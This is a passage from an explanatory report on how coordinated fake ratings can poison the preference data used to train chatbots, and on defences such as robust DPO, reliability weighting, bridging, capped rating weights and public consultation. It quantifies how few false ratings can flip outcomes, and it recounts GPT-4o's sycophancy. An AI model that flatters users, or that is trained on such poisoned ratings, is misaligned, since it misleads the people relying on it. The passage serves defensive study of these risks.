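| About 25% | 9%, 21%, 8% | 21%, 26%, 16% |

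The error terms helped in eight of the nine cases, but they didn't prevent a collapse when a quarter of the comparisons were false. Bukharin and colleagues also used them to train the language model Llama-2 7B on two existing sets of human preferences. A judge model rated its dialogue answers better than the starting model's 64% of the time, compared with 60% after ordinary DPO. The method also did better than DPO when the researchers reversed randomly chosen ratings, but an organised group wouldn't choose its targets at random.

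Both methods can backfire when honest people disagree. For example, the reward model might have only the 61 ratings for Mercury and the 60 for Venus to learn from. If the company sets ε at 17%, the method keeps the best-fitting 100 ratings, which are the 61 for Mercury and 39 for Venus, and discards 21 honest ratings for the right answer. With error terms and λ = 0.2, the reward model would predict that people choose Mercury 80% of the time, although only 50.4% did. A higher λ avoids this, but then the method corrects only ratings to which the reward model already assigns a very low probability.

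*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a newer method. Before training, it calculates how much reversing each comparison would change the model. It then removes the K comparisons with the largest effect, or gives them less weight, without trying to work out which ratings are false. K is the largest number of false ratings the company expects.

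Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and K is 50. Reversing any of the 50 most influential comparisons changes the training signal by 2 units, and reversing any other changes it by 0.2. Without trimming, an attacker who reverses 50 comparisons can shift the average signal by up to 0.10. With trimming, the attacker can shift it by only about 0.01, but losing honest comparisons can shift it by up to 0.11. The guaranteed limit is therefore slightly worse with trimming.

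The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit. Yang and colleagues say their theorem doesn't rank defences. In their experiments, removal helped most when the false ratings were concentrated among the influential comparisons. Their theory covers only a simple class of models, and they have done only preliminary tests on more complex ones.

Much of this work depends on assumptions about the attack. According to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), some methods assume a particular pattern of errors, which may be unrealistic, while others prepare for the worst case and tend to be too cautious. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) improves the guaranteed limit on error for one relatively weak kind of corruption. With 10,000 times as many ratings, the new limit becomes 100 times smaller, whereas an earlier one shrinks only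 10 times.

These guarantees are also a poor match for a campaign on one subject, because ε describes the whole dataset. If a company with a million ratings assumed ε was 1%, it would set aside 10,000 of them. Those 10,000 might not include any of the 21 false ratings that were the only ratings of a new product, even though 21 is far fewer than the company allowed for.

### Weighting raters by reliability

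Reward models usually learn from ratings that don't identify the rater. *PEBS* (2026) points out that this confuses differences between answers with differences between raters, since people use a 0 to 100 scale differently. It proposes *partial pooling*, which estimates each rater's habits partly from their own ratings and partly from everyone's. This can correct for a harsh or generous rater, but it doesn't measure whether a rater tends to be right.

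Dawid and Skene published the classic method for estimating reliability in 1979. It doesn't require any known answers. A simplified version works like this:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by how often they agree with these guesses.
3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

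Suppose two raters who are right 90% of the time say that the hottest planet is Venus, while three who are right 60% of the time say Mercury. A simple vote would choose Mercury by three to two. If the raters are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, weighting the votes by accuracy shows that Venus is 24 times as likely as Mercury.

The method can give more weight to raters who agree with each other than to raters who are accurate. Suppose ten honest raters answer many questions with two options, and each is right 60% of the time. Four fake accounts all give the wrong answer every time. The majority answer matches theirs on about 73% of questions, counting ties as half, but matches the average honest rater's on only 55%. From these figures, the method gives the four fake accounts a combined weight of 3.9 and the ten honest raters 2.2. The fake accounts would then decide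 every question, even if all the honest raters disagreed with them.

By the next round, the fake accounts appear to be right 100% of the time and the honest raters 40% of the time. Since 40% is worse than guessing, the method now counts an honest vote for Venus as evidence for Mercury. The group needed only 29% of the accounts because its accounts always agreed with each other, while the honest raters often disagreed.

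Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, has a simple filter of this kind. It removes contributors if less than two thirds of their ratings match the system's verdicts. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the system on simulated contributors, some of whom voted against every note good enough to publish. The filter removed many of these raters when they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of contributors, their votes had changed the verdicts so much that the filter no longer removed them, and the system published none of the good notes.

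Including questions with known answers would reduce this danger, though a group could still hide a few false ratings among many honest ones. Reliability weighting also requires that several people rate the same answers and that the company know which ratings came from the same person. Most chatbot feedback meets neither condition.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a method for finding the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

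One of their examples asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. These people expect most others to agree with them. People who know the right answer often know the mistake is common, so they also expect most people to say yes.

Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes and predict, on average, that 75% will say yes. The other 35 say no but predict that 70% will say yes.

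| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 73% | −8 points |
| No | 35% | 27% | +8 points |

A majority vote would give "yes", but the rule gives the correct answer, "no", because more people chose "no" than people expected. The predictions show that some people know something the majority doesn't.

The rule can also go badly wrong when people don't know how common a belief is. Suppose 10% of raters believe the Earth is flat. The other 90% predict that 3% of raters believe this, while the believers predict 15%. The average prediction is 4.2%, below the actual 10%, so "flat" is surprisingly popular and wins. Prelec, Seung and McCoy's proof requires people to start from shared assumptions and reason correctly from what they know, which is unlikely with conspiracy theories.

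A group can manipulate the predictions as well as the answers. In the Philadelphia example, 34 fake accounts would have to say yes to reverse the result if they also made the typical prediction that 75% of people would say yes. If they predicted that nobody else would say yes, nine would be enough, because they would raise the share who said yes while lowering the average prediction. Using the median prediction instead of the average would increase the number needed to 30.

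To use this rule, a chatbot company would have to ask users a second question after each rating. Most users don't even leave a rating, so the rule would suit a small survey about a disputed claim better than everyday feedback.

### How bridging works

*Bridging* scores an item by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with each other. Its best-known use is in X's Community Notes, and Meta uses the same core method for its own notes.

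A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. As Selvam and colleagues explain, the system predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general level, μ, is about 0.17. A lenient rater approves of most notes, and a high-quality note gets approval from most raters. The last term is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side, and negative if they are on opposite sides. The system finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty for large values, and uses no other information about anyone's views. In practice, viewpoint usually corresponds to political orientation.

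A note needs a quality score above 0.40 before X will display it. Suppose raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1, raters on the right have +1, and everyone has average leniency. Ignoring the penalties, the formula gives these results:

| Who rates the note helpful | Overall approval | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 on the left, none of 50 on the right | 50% | 0.33 |
| All 1,000 on the left, none of 50 on the right | 95% | 0.33 |
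| 80% of each side | 80% | 0.63 |

In the first row, the average of the two sides is 0.5, and subtracting μ leaves a quality score of 0.33. The difference between the sides goes into the viewpoint term. Adding 950 raters on the left doesn't change either side's average rating, so the quality score stays the same, although overall approval rises to 95%.

If nobody on the right has rated the note, the ratings could be due to either its quality or its viewpoint, and the penalties determine how much of the approval is attributed to each. Truong and colleagues use a penalty on quality five times as large as the one on viewpoint, so most of the approval goes into the viewpoint term. The quality score would be only about 0.14, even if a million people on the left approved.

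This protects the system well against a group that everyone recognises as partisan, but much less against a group whose members differ in politics. If flat-Earth believers on the left and right all approve of the same answer, their support looks like agreement between opponents. The bakery could likewise pay 200 people from across the political spectrum to praise spelt bread. X could give each person several viewpoint scores instead of one, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the system might then reward agreement between people who differ in writing style or sense of humour.

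### Accuracy, speed and manipulation

The research that Truong and colleagues review suggests that published notes are generally accurate, and that volunteers can be about as accurate as professional fact-checkers. The larger problem is that few submitted notes are published. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X published 8.3% of them, after an average delay of 26 hours. In one study, 74% of the misleading posts for which users had submitted accurate notes never displayed those notes. Some studies found that notes reduce the spread of false posts, but the evidence is weaker for the early hours, when posts spread fastest.

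A one-day delay would matter less in chatbot training, where the next update may be weeks away. The shortage of approved notes would be a bigger problem, because it suggests that bridging would discard many good answers.

Truong and colleagues measured this loss by giving X's published algorithm almost two million simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. Even when every rater was honest and the population wasn't polarised, the algorithm failed to publish about 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. The loss exceeded 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones fell short of the required standard. However, a note can fall short by very little. In the unpolarised case, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than a perfect selection.

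The algorithm was also vulnerable to groups that wanted to block notes. When 20% of raters voted against one side's helpful notes, the published share of that side's notes fell from about 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were unaffected. In other simulations, 5% to 19% of raters could block 90% of the helpful notes they targeted, depending on how polarised the other raters were and which notes they chose to rate. The exact thresholds depend on Truong and colleagues' assumptions about how people behave.

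Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite goal, getting a poor note published. Using X's real ratings, they calculated how many additional false ratings each recent note would need to cross the threshold, if the false raters appeared to hold a suitable range of views.

| Current quality score | Notes that fewer than ten false ratings could push above 0.40 |
|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% |
| Below 0.13 | 1.0% |
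| Below 0.24 (the median) | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 | 31.6% |

Fewer than ten ratings could therefore be enough for many borderline notes, but not for any of the worst ones. Selvam and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify the accounts. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, because of how the formula separates quality from viewpoint.

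These figures apply to the formula alone. Besides its search for matching accounts, X checks each score with the most active 0.1% of raters left out and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. As part of this research, it added a second score based only on ratings it had requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. The second score makes an attack harder because a group can't choose which of its accounts X will ask. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts.

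Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes. The team didn't attack the live system, so the study doesn't show how well these safeguards work together. It also left out the extra raters a note attracts once it is published, whose ratings can get a bad note removed.

Neither study tested bridging as a way to train a language model, and no AI company seems to have published such a trial using its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sparse data would be a major obstacle. In June 2025, the Community Notes dataset contained about 133 million ratings, an average of roughly 71 per note and 115 per rater. Chatbot ratings are far sparser, so a company would have to group similar answers together and link each person's ratings before it could estimate anyone's viewpoint.

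### Agreement across camps is not truth

People on the left and right can share a mistake. The belief that Mercury is the hottest planet, for example, has nothing to do with politics, so both sides would probably approve of it equally often. If 80% of each side approved, the wrong answer would get a quality score of 0.63 and easily pass. As with the jury theorem, a larger and more varied crowd doesn't help if its members have the same misconception.

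Bridging can also reject a true statement that one side dislikes. In the simplified example, if everyone on the left approves of a note, it still needs approval from about 14% of the right to pass. If only 10% of the right approve, the quality score is 0.38 and the note fails, however strong its evidence.

Defenders can reply that bridging was never meant to establish the truth on its own. Selvam and colleagues describe its aim as finding notes that people with different points of view consider helpful. Notes usually link to sources that raters can check, and research suggests that published notes are mostly accurate and increase trust in fact-checking. A majority vote would let the larger camp publish any note it liked.

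This defence works well for Community Notes but less well for chatbots. If no note passes, X can leave the post without one, but a chatbot still has to answer the user, and the answer both camps tolerate may be evasive.

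## Limiting what ratings decide and consulting the public

Filters and scoring rules can't correct a mistake that most honest raters share. A company can instead limit how much ratings change the model and use other evidence for questions of fact.

### A small weight for ratings

When OpenAI chooses reward signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, and whether users like them. Thumbs ratings directly measure only whether users like an answer, so a company can give them a small weight and use other scores for the other qualities.

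Suppose ratings have a weight of 0.1 and an accuracy score has a weight of 0.9. Venus scores half a point higher than Mercury on accuracy. As before, both answers were equally likely at the start, β is 0.1 and training reaches the optimum. The last column of the table also limits the lead that ratings can give one answer over another to 1 point before weighting.

| Raters who prefer Mercury | Says Mercury, ratings only | Says Mercury, with accuracy score | Says Mercury, with accuracy score and cap |
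|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| 75% | 75% | 3% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 3% |
| 99% | 99% | 52% | 3% |

The accuracy score easily outweighs a modest majority of ratings, but not a nearly unanimous one. An organised group could produce near-unanimity on a subject that few other people rate. With the cap, even unanimous ratings can multiply the odds of an answer by at most about 2.7.

The cap also limits the influence of honest users. Suppose a chatbot ends half its answers with a question, and 99% of raters dislike this. If the other scores are neutral, training with the cap would only reduce that share to about 27%.

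Giving user ratings a small weight protects the model only while the other signals stay strong, and OpenAI believes those signals weakened in its GPT-4o update. A company therefore has to test the balance again whenever it adds or changes a signal.

### Evidence from outside the ratings

An accuracy score needs a source of truth other than users' approval. The company can test code by running it, compare arithmetic with known answers, and have software look up facts about planets in a reference work. But if the company trained the checking software on users' ratings, that software might also score Mercury higher, and the accuracy score would reinforce the mistake.

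A chatbot can also search a chosen source while writing its answer. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering developers healthcare versions of its models that can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The bakery's 200 thumbs-up ratings couldn't change what such an index contains about spelt, but they could still affect how the model uses it if OpenAI trained on them.

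These checks work worst on subjects that reference works don't cover, such as a new product or a little-known local politician, and false ratings have the most effect on those same subjects. The company could give ratings no weight on such claims and train the model to express uncertainty, but it would first have to recognise which claims it can't check.

Experts can judge some answers that software can't. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that mental health experts guided an October 2025 change to how GPT-5 Instant responds to people in distress. Because the company picks its experts, an organised group can't join them by opening accounts. But a doctor who reviewed 100 answers a day would need about 27 years to review a million, so experts can check only a sample or the most disputed answers.

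Experts also miss problems. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

### Training towards written rules

A company can also write down how its model should behave and train the model to comply. Anthropic developed a method for this called *constitutional AI*, in which the rules are known as a constitution. Conitzer and colleagues describe two stages:

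1. The model answers a prompt. The developers draw a principle at random from the constitution and ask the model to revise its answer to fit it. They repeat this several times and train the model on the final version.
2. A feedback model reads a prompt, some of the principles and two answers. The developers record the probability it gives to each answer being the better one, and use these probabilities to train a reward model.

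Users' reactions play no direct part in either stage, so a thousand thumbs-up for an answer saying the Earth is flat would not change the model. But the feedback model has to interpret the rules, and its training may have included people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that a model it built to rank answers by the company's rules has this problem.

OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, include defaults that users can change, some more easily than others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may adjust its tone to hints from the user, but may depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on an explicit instruction. OpenAI doesn't want these defaults to "quietly drift based on vibes". A user can ask for an essay arguing that the Earth is flat, but a model that follows the Spec wouldn't offer that view just because the user seemed sympathetic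 to it.

The version of 29 October 2026 keeps this distinction. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model should not infer that someone wants a particular viewpoint just because it thinks they would like to hear it. In one example from the Spec, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives both supporters' and critics' views, while the bad one adopts the critics' view without saying so. The new text also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

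These passages are about the opinion of the person asking, but the same reasoning applies to public opinion. A chatbot answering objectively can report how many Americans believe in a UFO cover-up, but it wouldn't present that number as evidence that they are right.

OpenAI has moved in the other direction on style. Infobae reports that the October update removed most of the detailed style rules because OpenAI thinks the form of an answer should suit each user, and that OpenAI treats users' comments and context as evidence of what they want. This fits the distinction between ratings as evidence of truth and ratings as a statement of preference. But tone and content are hard to separate when, for example, someone asks about a bad business plan and wants encouragement.

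thezvi describes the Model Spec as a set of rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude stresses character and virtue. A rule such as "don't infer a political viewpoint" is easier to test than a trait such as honesty, but a trait may cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

Neither kind of document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach habits that conflict with it. If the rules forbid flattery but the ratings reward it, the model's behaviour again depends on how much weight training gives each.

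### What OpenAI has done since May 2025

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to change how it approves releases. Its safety tests could already block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and it used tests for problems such as made-up facts mainly to track progress. It committed to also blocking releases over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the results from users looked good.

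The table compares the main promises with what OpenAI has made public.

| Promise in May 2025 | Public evidence since |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | In March 2026 OpenAI listed sycophancy among the behaviours it assesses |
| Test whether models follow the Model Spec | In March 2026 it released a set of tests and a chart of results for successive models |
| Announce even subtle updates | Its release notes describe several changes of tone in 2026 |
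| Let behaviour problems block a release | No published case of a release blocked for sycophancy seems to exist |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Outsiders can't check this |

There is good evidence that OpenAI now has more tests, but only weak evidence that they have changed its decisions. OpenAI also promised to list the known limitations of each update, but its notes on the 2026 changes to ChatGPT's tone describe improvements and mention no limitations. It says its public tests of the Model Spec are few compared with the range of the rules and give only a "low-resolution view". These tests might show that a model had become less objective in general, but they would probably miss a single false claim about spelt.

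Flattery has also remained a problem. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed the GPT-6 model in ChatGPT to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot. The change applied to signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans, but not to the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI didn't say in its notice whether ratings had contributed to the flattery or whether tests had detected it before release.

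### Staged release and rollback

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. If problems appear, it can *roll back* to an earlier version. A rollback can happen quickly when software can measure the problem. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of answers. It did so less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags.

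Narrower changes can last longer. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spent on answers at two settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally shortened the time at a third setting, Extended, and didn't restore it until 4 February. The mistake affected users for 25 days, although it involved no retraining.

A false claim about one subject would be much harder to notice. Suppose a company compares a million answers from a new version with a million from the old one, and each million normally receives about 1,000 hearts. The two totals will often differ by 40 or 50 by chance. If ten of the new answers wrongly name Mercury as the hottest planet, and every user who sees one leaves a heart, the new total rises by only ten. Even if the company noticed the increase, the extra hearts would count in the new version's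 favour.

Small changes can also add up without failing any test. Suppose a company allows each update to agree with users' false beliefs at most 2 percentage points more often than the version before it. Ten updates that each add 1.5 points would all pass, but together they would add 15 points. The company can prevent this by comparing each version with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor.

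To catch specific false claims, the developer could keep a list of common misconceptions and ask each new version about them many times. If the old version wrongly named Mercury once in a thousand answers and the new one does so once in twenty, 100 attempts would produce about five wrong answers from the new version and usually none from the old. This only detects claims on the list, and a group could choose one that isn't there.

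A rollback also removes the good changes in an update and leaves the false ratings in the company's dataset. Unless staff find and remove those ratings, the next version may learn the same claim. If the claim became more common over several updates, the company may have no obvious version to return to.

### Who decides instead of the crowd

One criticism of all these measures is that they move power from users to the company. The company sets the weights, picks the reference works and the experts, writes the rules and decides when a model is ready. It may also have its own political or commercial interests. xAI told its annotators to watch for "woke ideology", which shows that a company can steer a model's opinions on its own.

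The companies partly accept this criticism. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* says that a small number of developers mostly set the values of AI models and that the public has little opportunity to take part. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec. People outside the company can comment, but staff from several departments approve the final version.

However, an open thumbs-up button gives people who rate often more influence than the rest of the public, and the company still decides how much their ratings count. Limiting that influence on questions of fact doesn't take away any right from users, since no majority is entitled to have a chatbot tell other people something false, such as that Mercury is the hottest planet. The objection is much stronger on questions of value, such as how blunt a chatbot should be or how it should discuss religion.

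Publishing the rules helps somewhat, because outsiders can then compare a model's behaviour with them. For example, OpenAI has publicly committed never to use system prompts in its own products to intentionally make ChatGPT less objective. But publication alone doesn't give the public a say in the rules, so companies have also tried public consultation.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), they asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They sought a sample that roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants could vote on proposed rules or add their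 own through Polis, an online platform for collecting and comparing opinions.

The Collective Intelligence Project thinks written rules suit public consultation because people can understand them and suggest changes. It considers constitutional AI, which uses such rules to train models, easier for the public to oversee than the usual training methods. People can vote on a rule about respecting different beliefs without reading thousands of answers, but nobody can tell from a thumbs-up what rule the rater had in mind.

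Anthropic's post on *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants agreed with parts of the company's constitution but had different preferences elsewhere. Anthropic then trained a new model on the public's rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that in tests the new model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on its tasks.

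This is good evidence that developers can train a capable model on rules chosen by the public. It doesn't show that the participants would have approved of the model's answers, or that those answers were more accurate. The experiment used a separate model, so the vote didn't change the rules for Claude.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers instead of rules. Roughly a third lived in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, gave reasons and wrote criteria for a good answer.

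OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This suggests that the Spec matched most participants' preferences, but the model's earlier training had included data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than the Spec.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's summary doesn't specify whether participants wanted more or less of that criticism. If they wanted less, following their preferences could have made the chatbot more reluctant to correct false beliefs, even without an organised campaign.

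OpenAI tried two methods of turning the rankings into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read everything if many more people take part.

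OpenAI's staff then decided what to adopt. In the Model Spec of 12 September 2025, they clarified the rules on confidential instructions and made several other improvements based on the consultation. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI did not adopt participants' preferences on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI explained that participants had judged each answer separately, without considering risks such as mass political persuasion or harm to children.

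Those are reasonable grounds for caution, but they also show that the participants could only advise, while OpenAI made the decisions. OpenAI didn't show the participants its final proposals, so it couldn't confirm that it had understood them correctly. It acknowledges that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate enough to the public.

A later survey covered many more people but had broader questions. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Nearly half put curing diseases among their top three hopes, and 64% feared that AI would cause job losses. A company can learn what people care about from such results, but not how a chatbot should answer a difficult question.

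### Why an invited sample is harder to flood

Anyone can use an open feedback button, so a group's influence depends on how many of its members use it. In a random sample of the public, a group's influence depends mainly on its share of the population.

Suppose a country has 200 million adults, and a flat-Earth society has 20,000 members. If all of them press a thumbs-up button, the company gets 20,000 ratings from the society. If the company instead invites 1,000 adults at random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is a member. The society would need 4.2 million members for a sample of that size to include 21 of them on average.

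This protection weakens if most people ignore the invitation. Suppose only 5% of invited adults take part, but every invited member of the society does. Members would then be 20 times as common in the sample as in the population, but still only about two in 1,000 participants.

The protection also depends on where the company finds its participants. Many surveys use online panels that people sign up for. If 1,000 members of the society joined a panel of 50,000, a random sample of 1,000 from the panel would contain about 20 of them. AI agents could also join, so the company would still need to check who is taking part. An open request on social media gives even less protection because people decide for themselves whether to respond, as they did when Musk asked X users for "divisive facts".

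Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing on research into stratified sampling and the selection of *citizens' assemblies*, groups of ordinary people chosen to represent a population. Stratified sampling means dividing the population into groups, such as age bands, and drawing people from each. This can stop young people from dominating a sample just because they use chatbots more. But a sample with the right mix of ages can still contain too many AI enthusiasts.

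The organisers must also decide whom the sample should represent. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone affected by an AI system, including people who never use it. Some, such as small children, would need someone else to represent them. By this standard, OpenAI's sample was far from representative of the world, since about a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

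### What a sample loses

In a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, whether the service has a million users or a billion. That is accurate enough for most broad questions. But about one person in a hundred has coeliac disease, so the sample would include only about ten people who have it. A result from those ten would have a margin of error of around 30 points, and perhaps none of them would have asked the chatbot about spelt. A feedback button open to all users is much more likely to reach the few people who have noticed a particular mistake.

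A consultation also covers far fewer answers. OpenAI's participants could have produced at most about 20,000 rankings, while Meta trained its reward model on a million examples. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so participants couldn't raise a subject it hadn't thought of. Participants in Anthropic's exercise could add their own rules, but general rules leave many details to whoever applies them.

Consultation is also slow. OpenAI published the results of its consultation on 27 August 2025 and the revised Model Spec 16 days later, but it still had to train models to follow the new text. Cursor, by contrast, retrains its coding model on users' reactions within hours.

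An invited sample also shares the population's misconceptions, including any about the planet Mercury. A citizens' assembly could hear from astronomers before it voted, but then the company could just ask the astronomers directly.

Ratings and consultation can still be useful together. If many users give a thumbs-down to blunt criticism, the company can show several versions of the criticism to an invited sample and ask how a chatbot should deliver bad news. The patients' complaint about spelt needs a doctor's judgment instead, because a survey would only show how many people know that spelt contains gluten.
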